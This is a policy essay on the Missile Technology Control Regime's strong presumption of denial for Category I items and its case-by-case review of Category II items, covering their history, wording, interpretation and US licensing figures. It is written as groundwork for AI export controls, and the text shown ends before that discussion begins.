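# Strong Presumption of Denial and Case-by-Case Review in the Missile Technology Control Regime, and What They Suggest for AI Controls

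## The Missile Technology Control Regime and its two categories

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 governments that coordinate their controls on exports of missiles, drones and the technology for making them. Seven governments announced it in April 1987. The members, known as Partners, share a two-part list of items (the Annex) and a short policy text (the Guidelines). Category I of the Annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, together with their most important subsystems. Category II covers most of the other things a missile programme needs, many of which have ordinary civilian uses. Under the Guidelines, governments start from refusal when considering a Category I export and judge Category II exports case by case. The United States has since written similar defaults into its export rules for AI chips and for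 model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

### Export licences, and what an arrangement among governments adds

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. A company that wants to export a rocket engine or a propellant chemical applies to its own country's licensing authority, naming the buyer and the intended use. The authority can approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it. In the United States, the State Department licenses most weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses most dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

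Most goods need no export licence, and governments publish lists of those that do. Because no list can cover everything, the MTCR Partners agreed in 2003 that each of them would also have "catch-all" controls. These require an exporter to get permission even for an unlisted item if the authorities have warned that it may be meant for a system to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

One country's refusal to export an item achieves little if a company in another country sells it instead. Members of a multilateral export control arrangement therefore agree on what to control and how to judge applications, and they tell one another what they have refused. The FAQ on the MTCR's website describes a "no-undercut" policy: before a Partner considers exporting an item that another Partner has reported as denied, it consults that Partner. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the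 Washington think tank CSIS that calls for much looser rules, describes the policy as a promise to refuse whatever any other Partner has refused, but the official description supports only a duty to consult.

According to the MTCR's own description of how it works, the Partners make no licensing decisions as a group, and each applies the Guidelines and the Annex under its own legislation and at its own discretion. An exporter who ships a guidance set without permission breaks the law of the country it ships from. If a government approves the same shipment contrary to the Guidelines, it breaks only a political commitment, because the MTCR is not a treaty, and the other Partners can only complain. The regime has no secretariat (the French foreign ministry distributes the papers) and no means of verifying what its members do. Governments raise doubts about a Partner's conduct bilaterally. Membership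 doesn't entitle a country to supplies either, because the Guidelines make no distinction between exports to Partners and exports to everyone else.

The Partners also can't do much about a country that builds missiles for itself or buys them from a non-member. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which prepares analysis for the US Congress, credited the regime with helping to block several missile programmes, but found that it could not stop North Korea from developing, producing and exporting missiles.

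The regime's 35 member governments, called Partners, must all agree to every decision, from admitting a member to rewording an entry in the Annex. Russia and Ukraine are both Partners. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) judged that consensus was already fragile and had become harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Even so, the Partners updated the Annex on 25 April 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

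### From a US directive to 35 Partners

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped several countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan, with space and research rockets. By the late 1970s this help looked less wise. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya conducted prominent missile tests between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India flew a satellite launch vehicle in 1980, six years after its first nuclear test. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was selling Scud ballistic missiles across the Middle East. CSIS lists these events as the background to a change in U.S. officials' thinking, as they began to treat missiles less like fighter aircraft and more like the nuclear weapons they might carry.

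President Ronald Reagan turned this into policy on 30 November 1982, in a then-secret White House directive, *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). It committed the United States to hindering the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and to seeking the cooperation of other supplier countries. The directive already contained something like the later two categories. Agencies were to refuse exports of missile technology that could benefit a foreign strategic missile programme. They would generally approve dual-use equipment, after reviewing the case, if it clearly had a valid civil or peaceful use and would be of no more than marginal help to a missile programme. The president could exempt certain friends and allies. The directive defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could carry a nuclear warhead "a significant distance", beyond the immediate battlefield,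 but it gave no figure and left the details for later.

Accounts differ slightly on how the talks that followed began. CSIS says the United States opened them among the G7 countries in 1982. Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau under the first Trump administration, writes in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that they began in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, with Canada and Japan joining later. The two accounts are consistent if American planning began in late 1982 and the negotiations themselves some months later. The seven governments had settled the main parameters by 1985. They announced the regime on 16 April 1987, and did so quietly, in part because some of them were lukewarm about giving up sales.

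The original Guidelines dealt with missiles for nuclear weapons. The Partners later widened their purpose to cover delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR dates this change to 1992, and it took effect for the United States on 7 January 1993 with the U.S. Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993). A later revision added the risk of terrorists acquiring controlled items. Apart from that addition and the catch-all controls of 2003, today's MTCR Guidelines match the 1993 text almost word for word.

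Membership grew fastest in the 1990s. Russia, Brazil and South Africa joined in 1995, Ukraine in 1998 and South Korea in 2001. India, the most recent member, joined in 2016. China, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea are not Partners. Governments outside the regime can follow the Guidelines unilaterally, and the MTCR lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as doing so.

### What each category holds

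Category I is short. The first of its two entries covers complete systems: ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, sounding rockets (which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere), cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones, provided they can carry at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The second covers the large pieces of such systems:

- individual rocket stages, and rocket engines above a set power
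- re-entry vehicles, which protect a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, with their heat shields
- guidance sets, and the mechanisms that steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust
- the devices that arm and fire a warhead

The specially designed factories for all of these belong to Category I too.

Space launch vehicles are on the list because, according to the MTCR, their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines' assurance that the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes. The assurance covers only programmes that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, and a country that can put a satellite in orbit has most of what it needs to deliver a warhead to another continent.

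Category II covers the rest of the Annex. The MTCR (2017) handbook, a US government guide for people who administer export controls, numbers these entries as Items 3 to 20, with a few gaps. They include small fuel-efficient jet engines, rocket nozzles, propellant chemicals such as hydrazine and ammonium perchlorate, machines for winding composite fibre, navigation instruments, flight computers, test facilities, stealth materials and simulation software. An airline, a chemical plant or a university laboratory might want some of these for purposes unrelated to missiles. The 1994 Annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump that an engineer may have designed for a missile but that works equally well with other corrosive fluids.

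Category II also includes complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far, however small their payload. The regime does not cover aircraft with a pilot on board.

Both categories also cover knowledge. "Technology" in the Annex includes blueprints, manuals, training and consulting, so an engineer may need a licence to teach a foreign team to cast solid rocket fuel. Published information and basic scientific research are not controlled.

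### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), a history of the negotiations by one of the negotiators, gives the fullest account of the numbers. Richard Speier joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to set up its non-proliferation policy office, and he worked on the regime for ten years. He writes that a Defense Department working group met on 3 June 1983 and tentatively defined which missiles it wanted to control, based on their payload, range and accuracy.

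The payload figure was based on an estimate from a staff member of "Z Division", a group at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory that studied nuclear proliferation. The staff member estimated that the lightest nuclear weapon the countries of concern were likely to build in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The working group chose 500 kg, near the bottom of the range, so that the threshold would cover nearly any missile able to carry such a weapon.

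The group set the range figure by looking at a map for the most compact region to which nuclear-capable missiles might spread, and it settled on Korea. A planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarized zone and still hit targets well beyond it, and about 300 km seemed the shortest range that would be of interest. Distances from a Crisis Group discussion of South Korean missiles illustrate the reasoning. Pyongyang is about 150 km from the demilitarized zone, so a missile with a range of 180 km can reach the capital but not the north of the country.

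The group also wanted to use a third number, controlling missiles accurate enough for half their shots to land within 10 km of the target. With a wider scatter, a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a sprawling city would do significantly less damage. This threshold was dropped from the definition of a complete missile but kept for subsystems. The 1994 Annex puts a guidance set in Category I if its error is no more than 3.33 percent of the range, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km.

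Vann Van Diepen, who led the US government's work on the MTCR for many years, notes in a foreword to Speier's history that it reflects its author's particular perspective, including a dislike of the State Department. That should matter little for the origin of two numbers in a Pentagon meeting, though the history is still one participant's account. If it is right, the line between the categories is based on how much American officials in 1983 expected a new nuclear power's first bomb to weigh and how far that power would need to send it, not on a natural boundary in rocketry.

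Chemical and biological payloads can weigh much less than 500 kg, so the 500 kg threshold fits the regime's wider purpose, adopted in 1993, less well. To address this, the Guidelines apply the strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, that a government judges is intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction, regardless of how much it can carry.

### Trading range for payload, and parts inside systems

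Payload and range have to be assessed together because a designer or owner can trade one for the other. With the same propellant, a rocket carrying a lighter payload is moving faster when its engine cuts out, so it flies farther. A drone can carry less fuel and more cargo. A seller could therefore describe a system as just under the threshold and leave the buyer to adjust it.

The Nautilus Institute, which studies security in Northeast Asia, discusses a South Korean drone that carries 2,000 kg of fuel. If its owner replaced 500 kg of the fuel with a 500 kg warhead, three-quarters of the fuel would remain. The institute estimates that an aircraft converted to carry such a warhead could still fly more than 300 km. It would then meet both the payload and range thresholds for Category I, even if nobody had designed it to carry a weapon.

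Under the Annex, governments should therefore consider the trade-off when they review complete systems or parts that might go into them. The Annex's definition of "capable" matters here, because an item counts as capable of a use if it is suitable for that use, even if no one has configured or modified it for that purpose.

A buyer might also try to get a controlled part by ordering something harmless that contains it. For example, a research rocket might fly only 150 km but have an engine powerful enough for Category I. If the rocket were exempt from the stricter rule, its buyer could remove the engine and use it in a missile. The Guidelines prevent this by treating any system that includes a Category I item as Category I. They make an exception where the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". The word "duplicated" makes the exception narrow, since a buyer who can't remove an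 engine may still be able to study it and build a copy.

The 1994 Annex also allows looser treatment in some cases. Governments may treat certain subsystems as Category II if they are designed for a less worrying use, such as a guidance set for a manned aircraft, as long as the export comes with a statement of its end use and the quantity suits that use.

The Guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for Category I items, whatever the purpose of the export. Governments may approve these exports only on rare occasions and, until further notice, may not approve any exports of production facilities. They decide on Category II items case by case, with no default answer unless they judge that an item is intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

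## The strong presumption of denial for Category I

The rule for Category I is entirely in the second paragraph of the MTCR Guidelines, and its wording has not changed since the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993). Writers still disagree about what it means. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* describes the presumption as a legal requirement to deny applications "absent extraordinary circumstances". CSIS says Category I exports merit an absolute prohibition, then adds that governments can permit them in rare cases. The paragraph does not mention extraordinary circumstances or absolutely prohibit Category I exports as a whole. The MTCR also does not create legal requirements, because only national law can do that.

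### The paragraph, clause by clause

Governments promise "restraint" over every item in the Annex, and "particular restraint" over Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose". An exporter therefore can't escape the presumption of denial by proving that the customer is a weather service or a satellite company. The presumption applies to a space launcher just as it does to a ballistic missile. An item's capability is enough to trigger it for Category I, but for other items it depends on a judgement about intent, based on "all available, persuasive information".

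The seven founding governments spent about a year and a half arguing over whether to treat space rockets this way. Bowen (1997) explains in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the question was difficult because controls would have to cover dual-use goods as well as munitions, could sour relations with developing countries, and threatened legitimate joint space ventures. According to Speier, in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, the overlap between space rocket and ballistic missile technology settled the matter. He also notes that a country can have satellites without its own rocket, since it can buy a launch commercially.

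The paragraph then sets out "a strong presumption to deny such transfers". A presumption determines what an official should decide when the reasons for and against an export don't settle the matter. Because this presumption is "strong", reasons that only slightly favour the export aren't enough to overcome it. The paragraph doesn't specify how much stronger the reasons in favour must be.

The presumption is about how to decide one application, while the commitment to authorise Category I exports "only on rare occasions" is about how many approvals there should be in total. A government that approved a Category I export every month would have trouble reconciling its record with that commitment, even if it had an excellent justification each time.

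Two conditions then apply to any approval. First, the exporting government must obtain "binding government-to-government undertakings", so a promise from the company that is buying the item doesn't suffice. The recipient's government has to promise three things:

- It will use the item only for the stated purpose.
- It will not modify or copy the item without the supplier's prior consent.
- It will not pass on the item, or any copy or derivative of it, without the supplier's consent.

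For other items in the Annex, the Guidelines call only for "appropriate assurances", and only where the export could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. The Partners therefore ask the countries they supply for a binding promise, although they have made no legally binding commitments themselves. *Missile Technology Controls Questions and Answers*, a guide to US licensing for exporters, refers to "Missile Technology Assurances" between governments that must be in place before the authorities approve and issue a licence.

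Second, the exporting government "assumes responsibility for taking all steps necessary" to ensure that the item serves only its stated use. As CSIS notes, this makes the supplier, rather than the recipient, responsible for verification. If a rocket engine sold for research ends up in a missile, the recipient has broken its undertaking, but the supplier has also broken its own commitment. The Guidelines don't specify the steps, but on a plain reading, a supplier that can't check on the item after delivery could hardly accept this responsibility honestly.

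Factory exports are banned, rather than subject to a presumption of denial that can be overcome. The paragraph reads: "Until further notice, the transfer of Category I production facilities will not be authorised." CSIS explains that exporting a plant helps create a new supplier. A country that buys a production line, rather than a fixed number of missiles, can keep building missiles and can also sell them.

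The ban applies to production facilities, which the Annex of June 1996, published by the U.S. government with the Guidelines, defines as equipment and specially designed software "integrated into installations" for development or production. The Annex defines "production equipment", such as moulds, jigs and test gear, separately, and lists the production equipment for rocket stages and other major subsystems in Category I alongside the production facilities. Read literally, the ban therefore covers an assembled production line but not a single mould made for a rocket stage, which faces the strong presumption of denial instead.

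The ban on production facilities doesn't cover blueprints or training either, although paragraph 4 calls for as much scrutiny and control of design and production technology as of the equipment itself. The ban applies "until further notice", but it has been in place since the regime began. When the Biden administration gave officials more discretion over Category I exports to certain partners in January 2025, it still excluded production facilities, according to CSIS.

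The paragraph ends by reserving the decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". Bowen observes that members have had a great deal of flexibility in reading the Guidelines because no international body keeps interpretation consistent. The White House used this flexibility in 2020, when it invoked "national discretion" to treat slower Category I drones as Category II. But the "sovereign judgement" clause covers the decision to transfer an item and does not mention a right to decide the item's category.

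### What an approval requires, in order

The Guidelines don't number the steps, but their logic gives a sequence:

1. The government establishes what the item is. If it is a Category I production facility, the process ends there with a refusal.
2. For any other Category I item, the government starts from refusal and weighs the application against the six factors in paragraph 3. Among these are the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the export would help someone to develop a delivery system, and the risk of terrorists getting hold of the item.
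3. It decides whether the case for the export is strong enough to overcome the presumption and unusual enough to count as a rare occasion.
4. It obtains the binding undertakings from the recipient's government.
5. It accepts responsibility for the end use, and so has to work out how it will check.
6. It notifies the other Partners before the transfer. The published Guidelines contain only a general promise to exchange information, but Christopher Ford, in his 2020 paper on New Paradigms Forum, counts such notice among the MTCR commitments of the United States.
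7. It issues the licence under its own law.

The undertakings are necessary for approval but not sufficient. A supplier could still refuse a recipient that offered every promise in step 4 if nothing in the first three steps had overcome the presumption.

### Case-by-case review that starts from refusal

Paragraph 1 of the Guidelines commits governments to considering all transfers of Annex items, including those in Category I, "on a case-by-case basis". Yet people who work on the regime, including Speier, use "case-by-case review" to describe the treatment of Category II, in contrast to the presumption of denial for Category I. This looks like a contradiction, since a government that has already decided to refuse a transfer isn't considering it.

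In case-by-case review, officials consider each application separately, looking at its item, recipient and end use. Under the strong presumption of denial, they begin each review from the position that the application should be denied. Ford compares this to a criminal trial. Each defendant gets a separate trial that starts from a presumption of innocence, and that presumption does not make the trial unnecessary.

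According to the MTCR handbook, partners consider every Annex item case by case, apply the "greatest restraint" to Category I, and have "greater flexibility" in Category II. An official must therefore read even a Category I application and base any refusal on its contents. For Category II, the official starts with no stated default answer. For a production facility, the official only has to determine whether the item really is one.

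### Presumption or prohibition

How firm the presumption should be is disputed. Ford made the fullest case for flexibility in the 2020 paper on New Paradigms Forum, while defending a new US policy of exempting slower drones. He argues that a presumption must be possible to overcome, because otherwise it would be an ordinary rule. Prosecutors overcome the presumption of innocence with evidence, and he notes that criminal justice couldn't function if they were unable to. In the text of the Guidelines, he finds that the nearest thing to a prohibition is the sentence on production facilities. He concludes that a government has always been free to approve any other Category I export if it has a "compelling reason" and the factors in the Guidelines justify it. Most observers and participants had assumed that the presumption was simply a ban, which he calls a "category mistake". A companion piece,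 New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, makes the same argument more briefly.

Other people close to the regime have stressed the firmness of the rule. A speaker in the Arms Control Association's *Complementary or Competitive?*, who seems to have been one of the regime's designers, acknowledged that some missiles are good, particularly defensive ones, and said the regime therefore needed to define what it aimed to control. The speaker considered a "strong, unambiguous line" absolutely necessary to coordinate governments' actions, and said that to "fuzz that line" is to begin to weaken control over the spread of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* similarly calls the stringent restrictions on Category I exports the heart of the regime.

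The drafting history also suggests that near-total refusal was the aim. According to a passage from Speier's history that CSIS reprints, the Pentagon working group of June 1983 suggested prohibiting the export of the complete missiles it had just defined, of complete plants for making them, and possibly of major subsystems. A country that wanted a missile would then have to assemble it from smaller pieces, which is hard.

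Both Ford and his opponents could cite that passage. The working group proposed a ban on both missiles and plants, but the text that seven governments agreed on banned only the plants and set a strong presumption of denial for the missiles. Whatever the Americans wanted in 1983, the founders put two different rules in the same paragraph, and reading the presumption as a ban ignores the difference. The conditions for approval also suggest that the presumption is not a ban, since there would be no reason to demand binding undertakings for exports that nobody could ever approve. Nor has it been an absolute ban in practice, since the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) records US exports of Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

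Ford is right that the presumption isn't a prohibition, but his comparison with criminal trials is less helpful on how hard it should be to overcome. Courts routinely convict people, and no rule of criminal procedure limits convictions to rare occasions, as the Guidelines do for Category I approvals. Ford himself writes on New Paradigms Forum that Category I systems are "effectively non-exportable except on rare occasions" under the traditional approach, which he wanted to keep for cruise missiles and other fast systems. That description is also consistent with near-absolute refusal. In New Paradigms Forum's *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, he also complained of a "reflexive" presumption of denial for all Category I systems. This describes how Partners behaved, and it suggests that most of them had been applying something close to a ban, whatever the text allowed.

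The Guidelines contain no test for when the presumption can be rebutted, so neither side can cite a published standard. "Compelling reason" is Ford's phrase, and "extraordinary circumstances" is the United States Studies Centre's. Ford concedes that Partners have not been "very forthcoming" about cases, "if any", in which they thought someone had rebutted the presumption, and he presents the 2020 policy as the first clear explanation of circumstances in which that could happen. By his account, the regime's central rule went 33 years without such an explanation. Confidentiality makes this worse. The foreword to Speier's history describes the MTCR as secretive and its texts as "routinely misunderstood to this day".

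An outsider who sees almost no approvals therefore can't tell whether governments are applying a ban or a demanding presumption to applications that deserved to fail. It is equally hard to challenge a government that claims a compelling reason, because there is no published body of earlier decisions to compare it with. The text is best read as calling for refusal in nearly every case, with a real exception that nobody has defined. Governments can therefore interpret the exception broadly or never use it.

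### A decision rule, as an illustration

The arithmetic below illustrates how a presumption can be strong without being a ban. It uses a textbook rule for deciding under uncertainty, which is not MTCR doctrine.

Suppose an official can go wrong in two ways, by approving an export that does net harm or by refusing one that would have done net good. Call the loss from a wrong approval L_A and the loss from a wrong denial L_D, and let p be the probability that the transfer does net good. Approving goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_A. Refusing goes wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L_D. Approval is the better choice when its expected loss is the smaller of the two, which is when

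p > L_A / (L_A + L_D).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 0.5, and the official approves anything more likely than not to do good. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong denial, the bar is 19/20, or 0.95.

Suppose officials judge an application 80 percent likely to do net good. If they consider a wrong approval and a wrong refusal equally bad, approving has an expected loss of 0.2 and refusing has one of 0.8, so they approve. If they consider a wrong approval 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, approving has an expected loss of 0.2 × 19, or 3.8, against 0.8 for refusing, so they refuse, even though they still think the export would probably turn out well.

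The rule also gives the clauses of paragraph 2 something to do. Good undertakings and real inspections might limit the damage from a bad approval, which lowers L_A. A compelling reason, such as an ally in urgent need, might make refusal more costly, which raises L_D. Either could rescue the same application:

| Situation | L_A | L_D | Bar | Result at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Approve |
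| Wrong approval far worse | 19 | 1 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| Safeguards limit the damage | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Approve |
| Refusal also costly | 19 | 5 | 0.79 | Approve, narrowly |

A prohibition, such as the ban on production facilities, corresponds to a bar of 1, which no application can clear. For the rest of Category I, Ford and the defenders of a firm line disagree partly about whether the bar is below 1 and partly about how far below. It is below 1, but the Guidelines don't specify by how much. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

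Under the rule, governments assess each application as if it were the only one. This is a serious omission in an arrangement among 35 governments, because one approval may change what happens in later cases. The Congressional Research Service reports that Van Diepen (2018), in *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, warned that relaxing Category I controls on drones could legitimise a later decision to relax them on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. An export that is harmless in itself can therefore have harmful effects unrelated to the item or the buyer.

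Other suppliers complicate the calculation further. If a country outside the regime will sell the buyer an equivalent item anyway, refusing prevents little harm and loses a sale, which is a large part of Ford's case for a more flexible policy. But suppliers also watch one another, so a refusal that helps keep the other Partners refusing prevents more than one export. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that when the United States announced its new approach to drones, critics' chief worry was that other producers of missiles and drones would sidestep the Guidelines too. An official could try to include both effects in L_A and L_D, but would have to guess how dozens of governments will respond.

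The calculation also doesn't limit approvals to "rare occasions". If many applications cleared a bar of 0.95, the rule would approve them all.

The 80 percent is also an estimate, often made by the government whose industry wants the sale, and a bar of 0.95 offers little protection if officials can persuade themselves that p is 0.96. Two governments could also assess the same export in good faith and arrive at different figures. The argument for an unambiguous line is strongest here. Applying a line at 500 kg and 300 km takes far less judgement than estimating how much good an export will do, and other Partners can more easily notice when a government crosses it, though they can't overrule that government.

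## Case-by-case review for Category II, and how it differs from a duty to report

A flow-forming machine moves rollers along a metal blank, pressing it onto a spinning mandrel until it takes the mandrel's shape. According to the MTCR handbook, manufacturers use these machines to make rocket motor cases, end domes and nozzles, as well as car wheels, gearbox parts and gas containers. The machine belongs to Category II, so a government that receives an application to export one has no default answer.

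The Annex entry covers machines that can follow a contour along more than two axes at once and that can be fitted with computer control units, "even when not equipped with such units at delivery". A seller therefore can't avoid the licence by shipping the machine without its control unit. The entry leaves out machines that couldn't make propulsion parts for a Category I rocket or drone. A general-purpose machine that can shape the motor case of a rocket stage falls in Category II, but tooling specially designed for that stage falls in Category I.

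### From application to decision

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell such a machine to a foreign company that says it makes car wheels, in a country with a small space programme. The manufacturer applies to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises exporters in its *Missile Technology FAQs*, which date from before 2013, to send technical specifications and evidence of the buyer's legitimate business, because officials may otherwise return the application without a decision.

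Paragraph 3 of the MTCR Guidelines gives officials six factors to weigh. The questions on the right are illustrations for this invented buyer.

| Factor | Question about the flow-forming machine |
|---|---|
| Concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Does the country have, or seem to want, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons? |
| The recipient's missile and space programmes | Is it developing solid-fuel rockets, which need strong, light motor cases? |
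| The significance of the transfer for developing delivery systems | Does it already have such machines, or would this one remove a bottleneck? |
| The end use, including the recipient's assurances | Does the factory exist, and does the machine suit wheels? |
| Relevant multilateral agreements | Does the exporting country have other commitments that cover the machine, for example in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear-related exports? |
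| The risk of terrorists acquiring the item | Could a terrorist group get hold of the machine and run it? |

The Guidelines do not weight the factors or set a passing score. Some factors concern the country and would count against any buyer there, while others depend on the particular sale. The handbook notes that vertical flow-forming machines can form larger parts than horizontal ones, so a wheel maker that ordered a vertical machine big enough for propellant-tank domes would have to explain why it needed one that large. The significance of a sale is harder to judge, because one more machine adds little to a missile programme that already has ten, but a programme with none may be held up for lack of one.

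American rules reduce the weighing to a single test. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology Controls* (2006), officials consider whether an export would make "a material contribution to the proliferation of missiles", and refuse it if so. This is firmer than the Guidelines, which only commit governments to taking the factors into account, though a lot depends on what officials regard as material. Congress added a requirement for China. BIS explains that the Secretary of Commerce must certify that an export of listed missile technology won't harm the American space launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or space launch capabilities. Certification can take several months, and only certain items for manned aircraft are exempt.

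The Guidelines also require assurances from the recipient's government about the machine's use, copying and resale whenever a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. For Category II, these assurances needn't be binding.

"Could contribute" is a low bar. The machine is on the list because it can make parts for large rockets, so on a literal reading, nearly every export of one needs a letter from the buyer's government, even if the buyer is in Switzerland. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* describes a looser practice, with end-use certification or verification "where appropriate".

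The MTCR's published principles on trade are also loose. Partners "should" obtain a statement from the end user about the item's purpose and location, and an explicit assurance that it will not be used to develop or produce delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Where possible, and if they think it necessary, they should also secure the right to inspect the item after shipment. An inspection would probably be better at verifying where an item is than how it has been used. A flow-forming machine is heavy and often needs a special foundation, so an inspector could easily confirm that it is still in the wheel factory, but would have more trouble finding out what it had made.

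If Commerce approves the sale, the licence also covers the minimum technology and software the buyer needs to install, run, maintain and repair the machine. The exporter would have to apply separately to give advice on shaping motor cases.

### When intended use changes the default

The strong presumption of denial applies to the same machine if the government concludes that someone means to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. If officials received intelligence that the wheel company was supplying a factory for nuclear missiles, they would start from refusal instead of weighing the application without a default.

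The switch also applies to complete missiles too small for the Annex, so a government that judged a rocket with a 100 km range to be meant for chemical warheads should presume denial. Officials make this judgement using factors that include the six in paragraph 3, so those factors help determine both whether the default changes and what then happens to the application.

The Guidelines attach different consequences to different degrees of suspicion:

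- If a listed item *could contribute* to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government needs assurances.
- If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item *may be intended* for one, the exporter needs a licence.
- If the government *judges* that a listed item or a missile *is intended* for one, it starts from refusal.

This leaves a gap for unlisted parts. A simpler machine tool is neither an Annex item nor a missile, so the text requires a licence for it but sets no default for granting or refusing one, even when the buyer's intentions are clear. American officials can fill the gap with their own test. BIS describes an exporter puzzled that the department had refused a machine tool on missile grounds when the tool wasn't listed for missile reasons. The bureau explained that the sale would have made a material contribution to missile proliferation.

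American catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods, apply to rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km in certain countries, whatever the warhead. That makes them broader than the Guidelines' switch to a strong presumption of denial, which depends on an intention to deliver weapons of mass destruction. But they are also narrower, because they exempt the nuclear delivery programmes of NATO's recognised nuclear powers and the Guidelines do not.

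### How often the United States refuses

Two official reports give figures for the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use Category II items and the manufacturing equipment for Category I. The US Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) covers fiscal year 2000, and the 2006 report covers 2005. The percentages in the last row are calculated from these figures.

| Outcome | 2000, all missile-related applications | 2005, listed items | 2005, catch-all |
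|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 717 | 793 | 101 |
| Denied | 46 | 5 | 35 |
| Returned without action | 139 | 31 | 176 |
| Still pending | 40 | not given | not given |
| Denials as a share of approvals and denials | 6% | 0.6% | 26% |

The US Department of Commerce offers two explanations, other than lenient review, for the 0.6 percent refusal rate for listed items in 2005: exporters don't usually pursue sales that they expect officials to reject, and most applications are for countries that raise no missile concerns. Two applications for exports to Britain made up more than half of the year's $2.1 billion in approvals. Officials refused about a quarter of the catch-all applications that they decided, as one would expect from a control that applies only when someone already has reason to worry about the end use. They returned more catch-all applications than they refused, often because a rule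 change had removed the need for a licence or because a review had found nothing wrong.

The figures for 2000 aren't directly comparable, because about a third of that year's applications were for ordinary goods that weren't on any specific control list. In March 2000 the United States replaced its policy of denial for exports of such goods to certain Indian and Pakistani organisations with a presumption of approval. Applications of all kinds rose from 469 in 1999 to 942 in 2000, and the US Department of Commerce attributed the increase partly to this change. Many exporters had presumably not bothered to apply under the policy of denial, so a default can have an effect before officials review any application.

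A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a review is lenient. Settling the question would require a count of the sales that exporters abandoned, and neither report includes one.

### How one refusal constrains the other Partners

When a Partner refuses to export a listed item, it notifies the others through the French foreign ministry, which has been the regime's point of contact since 1990. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes how France circulated these notices on paper until 2006 or 2007, when the Partners began using a protected database called ePOC. They also use ePOC to share information about missile programmes of concern and illicit attempts to acquire technology, and both the notices and this information are confidential.

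Suppose the United States refuses the wheel company, which then tries an Italian manufacturer. Under the no-undercut policy, Italian officials must consult the United States before they consider the sale. They may still approve it. The US Department of Commerce acknowledges that "national discretion remains the ultimate decision-making authority". But they would know about the American refusal, and American officials would have had a chance to explain their concerns.

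For this reason, Category II gives Partners less discretion than it appears to. In Category I, every Partner is supposed to start from refusal, so another Partner's denial adds little. In Category II, Partners can reasonably disagree about a machine that makes both wheels and motor cases, but the other 34 must take into account a refusal by the most cautious of them. The policy also protects the cautious government's industry from losing the sale to a competitor in a less strict country.

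American descriptions of the commitment vary in strength. BIS describes a duty to consult only about the same or similar items for the same end user. The US Department of Commerce describes a stronger commitment "to honor the denial of licenses by other members", which could explain why CSIS read the policy as a promise to refuse.

The practice has several gaps. The handbook lists 16 countries that produce flow-forming machines, including China, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are not Partners. The wheel company could approach a supplier in one of those three countries without triggering a consultation. A buyer could also apply under a new company name, which Partners might not connect to the earlier denial. And when an exporter abandons a sale because it expects a refusal, there is no denial to report, so the other Partners learn less from the notices as exporters get better at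 anticipating refusals.

According to BIS, the no-undercut policy also doesn't apply to catch-all denials of items outside the Annex, although many governments take them into account anyway. If the policy already excluded these denials in 2005, up to 35 of the Commerce Department's 40 missile-related denials that year created no duty to consult, even though officials had particular grounds for suspicion in those cases.

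### Lists that set an answer and lists that set a report

In the MTCR, an item's category affects how likely a government is to approve its export. A tiered list can instead leave that decision to each government and use the tiers to determine what governments must report to one another.

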